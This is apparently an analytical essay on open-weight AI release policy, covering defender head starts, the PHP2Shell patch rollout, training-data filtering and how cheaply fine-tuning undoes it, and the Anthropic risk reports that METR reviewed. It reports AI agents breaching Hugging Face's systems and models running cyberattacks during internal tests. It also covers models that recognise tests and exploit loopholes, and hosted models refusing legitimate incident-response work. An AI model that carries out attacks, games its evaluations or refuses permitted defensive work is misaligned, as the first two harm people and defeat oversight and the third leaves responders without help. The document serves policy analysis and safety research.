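A defender-first release gives a real head start only if the chosen defenders finish putting their protection in place before two other events: sophisticated attackers finding a substitute, and the public release. Let μ be the rate at which these defenders deploy protection, and τ the length of the head start in years. The probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

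The first part of the formula is the chance the defenders would have of beating the attackers if the race had no time limit. The second part reduces that chance because the public release ends the race. The table shows the formula's results for two pairs of rates that Commey uses as examples.

| Length of head start | Fast defenders, slower attackers (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
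|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Six months | 60% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

In the right-hand column, waiting longer than six months can look cautious but adds almost no protection, because attackers usually have a substitute by then. Commey recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date.

The formula describes one typical defender. It leaves out patches that don't work, defenders who are much slower than average, and leaks from people who got the model early. At least two of these omissions mattered in October 2026, when defenders tried to repair PHP.

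### The defence of Hugging Face

The July intrusion by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case in which open weights helped a defender. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. They then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the attack using a language model that sorts security alerts.

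To find out what the agents had done, the company needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried hosted models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' guardrails couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

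Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to help reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company.

This supports the claim that open models can help defenders, but it doesn't quite support the letter's claim that defenders need *comparable* ones. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation identified an unreleased internal model as the main cause of the intrusion. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough to read the logs. So the case is evidence for keeping moderately capable open models available, but it is much weaker evidence on whether to release the most capable ones.

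It also doesn't show that the help had to come from a published model. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised companies to have a suitable model ready to run themselves. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, pointed out that no frontier provider offered a verified way for legitimate investigators to get past the guardrails. Commey suggests that providers could create an emergency mode for identified responders, with logging and a later review. That would have solved the problem of refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

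### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without a password. The case is a good test of how quickly defenders can use what AI finds, but not a direct test of open release, because the people who checked PHP's code used services from Anthropic and OpenAI.

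An audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and every possible repair risked breaking other software. The small team repeatedly started and abandoned work on it. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. Calif had used AI to help develop working attacks, and the repair became the team's top priority. The public patches came out ten weeks later, on 21 October.

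During those ten weeks, the maintainers tried something very close to a defender-first release, but of a patch rather than a model. They gave the patch to the largest web hosts first, so that the hosts could protect as many websites as possible before attackers learned about the flaws.

The secret partly leaked, and rumours appeared on social media two days before the patches. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the PHP Foundation says the security firm Chainguard released the repaired software early on the last day, which let attackers study the repair before most users had it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws even earlier, four days before the patches. It is not known whether these attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

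Even so, CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found none of the feared mass exploitation in the first five days, though 1,187 internet addresses had sent attack requests. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attacks had succeeded by 26 October against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation.

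Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the coordinated release and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The second explanation is worrying because better models would presumably make such flaws easier to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had a much more reliable attack, which it kept private.

The slowest part of the defence was getting people to install the patches. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that nearly 30 million servers still hadn't been updated after two weeks. Such counts vary a lot with the method, and another analysis that Greig cites found only 5.1 million addresses running PHP at all. But Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, partly because the maintainers no longer support older versions. A developer who waited for every system to be safe would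 therefore never publish a model, so Commey's milestones would have to require less than complete safety.

The case gives some support to delaying the release of models that are much better at finding flaws. OpenAI and the security firms Trail of Bits and Wiz found the same PHP flaws in their own audits, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found them too. If a model of that quality had been freely available in August, the maintainers might have had no head start. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, which would have been long enough to write this patch but not for everyone to install it.

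Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if someone repairs them. Whittaker mentions that the PHP Foundation was getting more bug reports with about the same number of contributors. A better model, open or closed, could lengthen such a team's list of unrepaired flaws unless the model also helps write and test repairs.

### Why biology may be different

Once a software patch exists, copying it costs almost nothing, and a careful company can install it the same day. Companies can also use stopgaps. CrowdSec's filter for blocking PHP2Shell requests was running almost four hours before the official patch came out.

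A vaccine has to go through trials, factories have to make the doses, and health workers have to give them to people. Amodei calls this a multi-year task even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for covid-19 vaccines. The first of those vaccines were in use about a year after scientists identified the virus, so his description fits protecting a whole population better than inventing a vaccine, though a pandemic can do enormous damage in the time either takes.

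Suppose attackers need a year on average to find a substitute for a withheld model. By the formula for a head start, if the developer never released the model, defenders who need ten weeks, as PHP's maintainers did to produce their patch, would finish first about 84% of the time. Defenders who need three years to protect people against a new virus would finish first only 25% of the time, even if the model was never released. The one-year and three-year figures are invented, but with any realistic figures, defenders would probably still do better in software than against viruses.

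In biology, a short delay before release would not give defenders enough of a head start, which suggests that a model that could really help someone cause a pandemic should stay under hosted access for much longer, or permanently. Release may also add less to biological defence. If trials and manufacturing are the main delays for a vaccine, giving every laboratory the weights won't speed it up much. In Commey's model, q would then be small for defenders even if it were large for attackers.

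But attackers face practical obstacles in biology too. They have to obtain materials and make the virus, and the novices in Hong's laboratory trial struggled with much simpler work. Amodei's asymmetry depends on future models removing most of those obstacles while leaving the defenders' obstacles in place.

### What would settle the balance

Researchers can already make most of the necessary observations for software. They could follow many newly discovered flaws and record when defenders produced a patch, what share of systems had installed it after each week, and when attackers first used the flaw. If most systems were usually patched before the attacks began, a defender-first release would be worth the delay. Researchers would also need to find out how many attackers used open models because they had no other option, since release helps that group most in Commey's example. Gold Eagle,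 a clearinghouse the White House announced in July to pass on flaws that AI finds, could supply some of the data on patches, but the announcement gave no repair times.

Hosted providers could help settle how much defenders gain from open release by publishing how often they refuse legitimate security work and how long they take to grant an exception. If a company under attack could get an exception within minutes, the Hugging Face case would be a weaker argument for open weights.

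In biology, nobody can wait for a record of attacks. Amodei wants rigorous tests before release, which could show how much a model helps someone trying to make a dangerous virus, but not how long a defence takes. To measure that, governments could run timed exercises with a harmless virus, from the first sample to doses ready for use, and compare teams with and without the model. If the model saved only a few days of a process that took years, broad release would do little for defenders. If it removed most of the delay, Amodei's main reason for expecting attackers to have the advantage in biology would be much weaker.

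## Whether safeguards can survive open release

Much of the conflict between openness and safety would disappear if a developer could publish a capable model without its dangerous abilities and nobody could afford to put them back. Universities and start-ups would still get the weights, while attackers would gain little. Advocates of openness and advocates of safety therefore both have a stake in research on such safeguards. Amodei's Anthropic statement calls one line of this research promising, and Hedlin's plan for American open models at the frontier depends on the research succeeding.

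### Safeguards on the server and safeguards in the weights

Monitoring, filters and bans need the developer's control of access, so developers can't rely on them after release. Only safeguards inside the weights are present in every copy. The most familiar is refusal training, which people can often undo. Another is unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which has four co-authors from AISI, inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their protection withstands thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers test these methods, the best last for only several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.)

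A few designs, such as split deployment, fall between the two groups. In split deployment, the developer publishes part of the model and keeps the rest on its own servers. Users can't run the whole model independently, so this isn't an open-weight release in the usual sense, though it could be a step towards one. Splitting the model also slows it down, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

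*Open Technical Problems* accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any known safeguard in a model's weights, so the practical aim is to make removal too expensive or difficult to be worthwhile.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this approach, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got ordinary text and others got text without material related to biological weapons.

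The filter first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest of the documents. The milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a small AI model to find and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

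O'Brien's team then tested the models on harmless questions about related biology. They had to repair the test first, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. In the version that best prevented guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in other subjects, reading or common sense, though they warn that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

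The researchers tested the protection by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. It withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times more than the best safeguards added after training had withstood. It also survived fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, which quickly broke an alternative safeguard called circuit breaking. This matters because honest users could remove a less durable safeguard by accident while adapting a model to their work.

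The protection failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information could also read it themselves, so the model might add little. That is reasonable for a single fact but less reassuring for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. A model without knowledge of a field may search it badly, as a human novice would. *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

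### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 for an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

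O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power is a weak barrier, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting the text. The research collection they used, together with its tests and those for related subjects, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. But they don't know how much of that material an attacker would need.

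Maiwald's team, which included researchers from AISI, studied a case in which the data left out of training are easy to find. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. They help scientists design proteins, and developers usually publish their weights. Some developers already leave viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins barely affected the models' performance on other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size, because the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations. However, most of this effect came from one family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some others.

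Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost abilities and cost no more than about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Protein sequences are available in public databases, so the barrier O'Brien's team hoped for hardly exists here.

### Stronger filtering and active suppression

An otherwise harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

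The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents instead was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but filtering also made it slightly worse at biology. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method.

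Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but was not noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. To refuse, it apparently only had to recognise that a subject was unfamiliar.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. Training normally makes a model better at predicting text, but every 50 steps they adjusted the weights to make it worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover as one protected by filtering alone. Their smallest model needed only three times as much, so suppression may work better in larger models.

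The protection was still slight in absolute terms. The larger model recovered after about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did, though its general performance hardly changed.

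O'Brien and colleagues had earlier tried to strengthen filtering by teaching their models false biology, with little success. The false documents often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making them familiar enough with the subject to guess.

### Training with removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model for the public and another for vetted experts, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM for getting both models from one training run. AE Studio did the work with Anthropic.

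GRAM adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Training on general text always updates the shared weights. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Specialist knowledge therefore collects mainly in the module. The developer can later delete the module, leaving a model much like one never trained on virology.

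A developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and host the complete model for approved users. Deleting a module is much safer than switching it off, because anyone who downloaded a complete model could switch the module back on.

Roland's team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented specialised code. The team trained the model on 16 billion tokens of general material and about 40 million on each specialist subject. Deleting modules was about as effective as filtering at removing knowledge, and it barely affected general performance. The result also held after fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens, though the team expects a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

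GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject label. On the subjects the researchers wanted to remove, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the GRAM model only matched an ordinary model at 60%. Filtering let the unlabelled specialist text into the shared weights, whereas GRAM directed much of what the model learned from it into the right module.

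This matters because real filters make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The paper's own method, a forerunner of GRAM, also handled unlabelled text better than filtering did, but it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

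| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Knowledge removed | How well the removal lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Withstood up to about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens to undo, compared with 13 million for unlearning |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning |
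| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology and other specialist subjects | Similar to filtering after about 500,000 tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | At most about $80 of computing time to undo |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens to undo, compared with 0.1 million for filtering alone |

These results can't be ranked, because the tests differ too much. Strict filtering withstood 92 million tokens in Shilov's study but only about 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's, although their model was four times as large. Glarou and Jaggi also removed a different subject and gave the attacker the most efficient training settings they could find. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a field-wide crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, and offers a common set of nine attacks, which it applies to 21 open-weight models. Until researchers agree on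 such tests, a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" means little without the details of the attack.

### Much larger models

The largest open models have trillions of parameters, hundreds of times as many as any model in the table. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied a method related to GRAM to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. But these experiments removed unwanted behaviour that already trained models had picked up in further training, so they don't show that the method can keep dangerous knowledge out of models that large.

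Roland's team found that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. This is only partly encouraging, because the team also reports that the larger models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms, which is what matters to an attacker.

Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems* lists both possibilities as unresolved. It also reports that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how they filtered their data or how much they removed, so it is hard to tell whether such a failure comes from the filter or from the size of the model.

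### Separating hacking from programming

Filtering seems to work best for knowledge that comes from a small and recognisable part of the training text. Much of virology is specialised knowledge of this kind. Filtering works poorly for general tendencies, such as being rude or willing to help with harmful requests. Hacking is harder to classify, because the knowledge of ordinary code that lets a model repair a flaw may also let it exploit one.

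GRAM's results show that a developer can remove much of what a model learns from security papers, but they don't show that the remaining model would be bad at hacking. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, while the shared weights learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text and didn't test whether it could hack. They also warn that it may be impossible to separate skills cleanly where they overlap.

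Even a successful separation would deprive some legitimate users of knowledge they need. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack on its systems in July, and a model with no knowledge of hacking might have been useless for that. The case for these methods is therefore much stronger in biology, where fewer users need the dangerous knowledge and most of them work for institutions that a developer could vet.

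### Whether developers would use them

Filtering takes little compute, but a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter removed too much or too little, and then have to start again. GRAM would make training more complicated, and nobody yet knows how it interacts with the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Anthropic hasn't used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

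The burden of safeguards also falls on the developer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Several Chinese open models became popular despite weak safeguards, so many customers evidently don't insist on strong ones. A developer that removes biology knowledge from its model for safety may lose biologists to a rival that keeps it, and an attacker can use the rival's model too.

There are some signs of interest. Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which describes careful selection of training data as a durable but incomplete defence. GRAM might also appeal to a company that wants to sell the full model to vetted customers and give away a reduced version.

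Developers would have a stronger reason to build lasting safeguards if release tests included deliberate attempts to restore dangerous abilities. *Open Technical Problems* identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release, though Thinking Machines has since done something similar with its Inkling models. If passing were a condition of release, a company could publish a model it would otherwise have to withhold by giving it safeguards that last, but safeguards that can be undone for $80 wouldn't be enough.

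## Whether evidence can arrive in time to act on

Testing whether a model's safeguards last can prevent harm only if someone runs the test and acts on the result before the weights are public. AI policy as a whole has the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers therefore have to choose between acting on weak evidence and possibly acting too late.

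The review in which Bengio's team describes this dilemma also illustrates it. It came out in February 2026 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by April the best models could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but anyone who planned around the review would have been badly out of date within two months.

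### Three delays

Evidence can change policy only after three steps, each of which takes time: researchers measure a capability, people agree on what the measurement means, and a rule based on it takes effect.

A model's abilities are hard to measure when they exceed the range of the available tests. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, a new Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR would have had to write harder tasks to find the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that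 abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Trials with people take even longer. The results of Hong's laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, came out in February 2026.

Agreement can come quickly when a result is dramatic. When AISI measured a large jump in the hacking skills of two closed models in April 2026, international warnings followed. Agreement takes longer when the evidence is ambiguous. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained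 very uncertain about it. If people with that much access can't settle a question, a legislature is unlikely to do so quickly.

Even after people agree, legislators have to draft and pass a law, and companies and regulators need time to prepare for it. In California, a year passed between Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of the narrower SB 53.

### A law that comes a year late

Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous hacking ability in month 0, and lawmakers pass a law the same month. The law's main duties begin 18 months later, as in the SAFE AI Act. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI measured in July, they reach the same ability in months 4 to 7. The duties then begin 11 to 14 months too late. The table compares this with three other cases. The delays in the last two are invented.

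| Case | Open models reach the ability | Rule takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers pass the law in month 0 | Months 4 to 7 | Month 18 | 11 to 14 months late |
| The same law, with the lag AISI found for most of 2025 | Months 6 to 10 | Month 18 | 8 to 12 months late |
| Measurement takes two months and agreement takes ten | Months 4 to 7 | Month 30 | 23 to 26 months late |
| A law is already in force, and an agency needs three months to test and act | Months 4 to 7 | Month 3 | 1 to 4 months early |

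The example's main assumption is that the lag won't change, which AISI says is uncertain. The lag might be shorter, since Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack, in one of ten runs, about three months after the first closed model did. It might also be longer, because open models hadn't matched the most recent jumps when AISI published its estimate. If they needed two years to catch up, the same law would be six months early. AISI also measured only hacking, so the example can't be used to predict when open models will reach a dangerous level in biology.

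It also assumes that the law binds whoever publishes the open model. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American or European law might take effect in time and still not prevent the release.

A late law is still useful because it covers later models. With a lag of four to seven months, this law would be in time for abilities that closed models first showed at least 11 to 14 months after it passed. It would come too late for the abilities that prompted it, and nobody can recall the open models released in the meantime. To act in time, lawmakers therefore have to pass the law before anyone has measured the danger, either by relying on a forecast or by writing a law that takes effect when a test shows the danger.

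### The record of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

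| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
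| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. First, he didn't know whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he underestimated how much progress a small rise in a low score can represent. On a test like FrontierMath, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a high score than it looks.

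Todd does record errors in the other direction. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. But his method is somewhat biased towards finding forecasts too slow. If someone predicts a score for December and a model passes it in April, the forecast has already failed, whereas a forecast that is too fast can't fail until its deadline. This bias can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could make the overall record look more one-sided than it is.

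AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite picture. By mid-August it had settled five of the 12 forecasts it tracked, and four had failed because they predicted too much too soon. Those four included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The sample is tiny, and it is also biased because the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to come from people who expect dramatic change.

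Forecasts about harm matter more to a regulator than forecasts about test scores, and their record is different. Before Hong's laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected too much of both the novices and the models. A government should probably expect capabilities to arrive sooner than experts say, but it has no comparable reason to assume that harm will follow as quickly.

AI could make forecasts faster and cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But he lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge, and lawmakers need these most, for example to know how much a law would change the chance of an attack. Such forecasts are hard to score because, if the law doesn't pass, nobody finds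 out what would have happened if it had. That also makes good forecasters hard to recognise.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Evidence that arrives in time may still be too weak to rely on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models, including two it hadn't released. One section concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organisation's systems might act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it raised the rating to "low" because its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

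Anthropic bases the rating on several claims. Its models probably can't hide strong abilities. The misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that is present in all situations. If something goes wrong, its safeguards would probably limit the damage. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it thinks.

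In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

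METR therefore agreed with the rating on grounds that may not last. Limited capability is a good reason to think today's models are safe, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the next ones. METR had also been unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities when it tested the model in June. If models become capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the case for safety will have to rest on alignment and safeguards, where METR found the evidence much weaker.

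In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. By the time the review appeared, the July models it covered were three months old.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment sets a threshold, a test for it and a required response in advance. This shortens the delay after measurement, because people have already argued over what to do. It also keeps much of the option value of waiting, since developers don't have to carry out the response unless a model reaches the threshold. In the last row of the timing table, likewise, the law is already in force, so the only delay is for testing and acting on the result.

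Most such commitments are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models improved, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a commitment can work. The company had promised stricter protections (AI Safety Level 3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it activated the protections because its testing could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters against a narrow range of weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies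 also released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

The commitment didn't settle the dispute over the standard of proof, because someone still had to decide what an inconclusive test should trigger. Anthropic treated doubt as a reason for protection, which is a precautionary rule inside an evidence-based one. Another company could have adopted the same threshold, obtained the same result and waited for proof before acting.

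Hong's laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, came out nine months later. If Anthropic had waited for it, Opus 4 would have been in use without those protections in the meantime, and the company still wouldn't have had a clear answer because the trial was too small. The filters can block honest biologists, but Anthropic could have relaxed the protections if later evidence was reassuring.

An open-weight developer with the same inconclusive result would have had a harder choice. Filters on a server don't protect a downloaded copy, so the developer would have had to withhold the weights, release them in stages, or train the model to lack the dangerous knowledge. All of these are more burdensome than adding a filter, and a staged release only postpones the decision. If-then commitments are therefore easiest to keep for hosted models. Open-weight developers have to respond before release, and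 acting on inconclusive evidence is a greater burden for them.

### Vague thresholds and unnoticed failures

Some thresholds are too vague to trigger anything. Anthropic's policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research. According to SiliconANGLE, the company thinks this could become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". To apply that test, someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Anthropic said in August that its models hadn't reached this point, but that it was less confident than before. Part of the difficulty, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security side of the report, is that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. Models did too well on them for the scores to be informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*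 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Developers can reply that they could make some thresholds much more precise. For example, it is clear whether a model can complete AISI's simulated network attack without help, and AISI can date the first success to April 2026. But a precise threshold may measure the wrong thing, since that network has no active defenders. For abilities that nobody can test as directly, a developer could set the threshold low and respond even if it is unsure whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

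The response can also fail after a company has promised it. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap it did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A commitment therefore needs checks on whether the safeguards work, as well as tests of the model.

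### Who runs the tests

A developer that tests its own model has a financial reason to find it safe. Outside review is the usual response, and it has had some effect. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's February report, concluded that the section didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

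Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

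METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. METR can say that a threshold may have been crossed, but it can't make Anthropic respond. The public also can't easily check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. That may be true, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust an evaluator whose access depends on the company.

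### Commitments that can be rewritten

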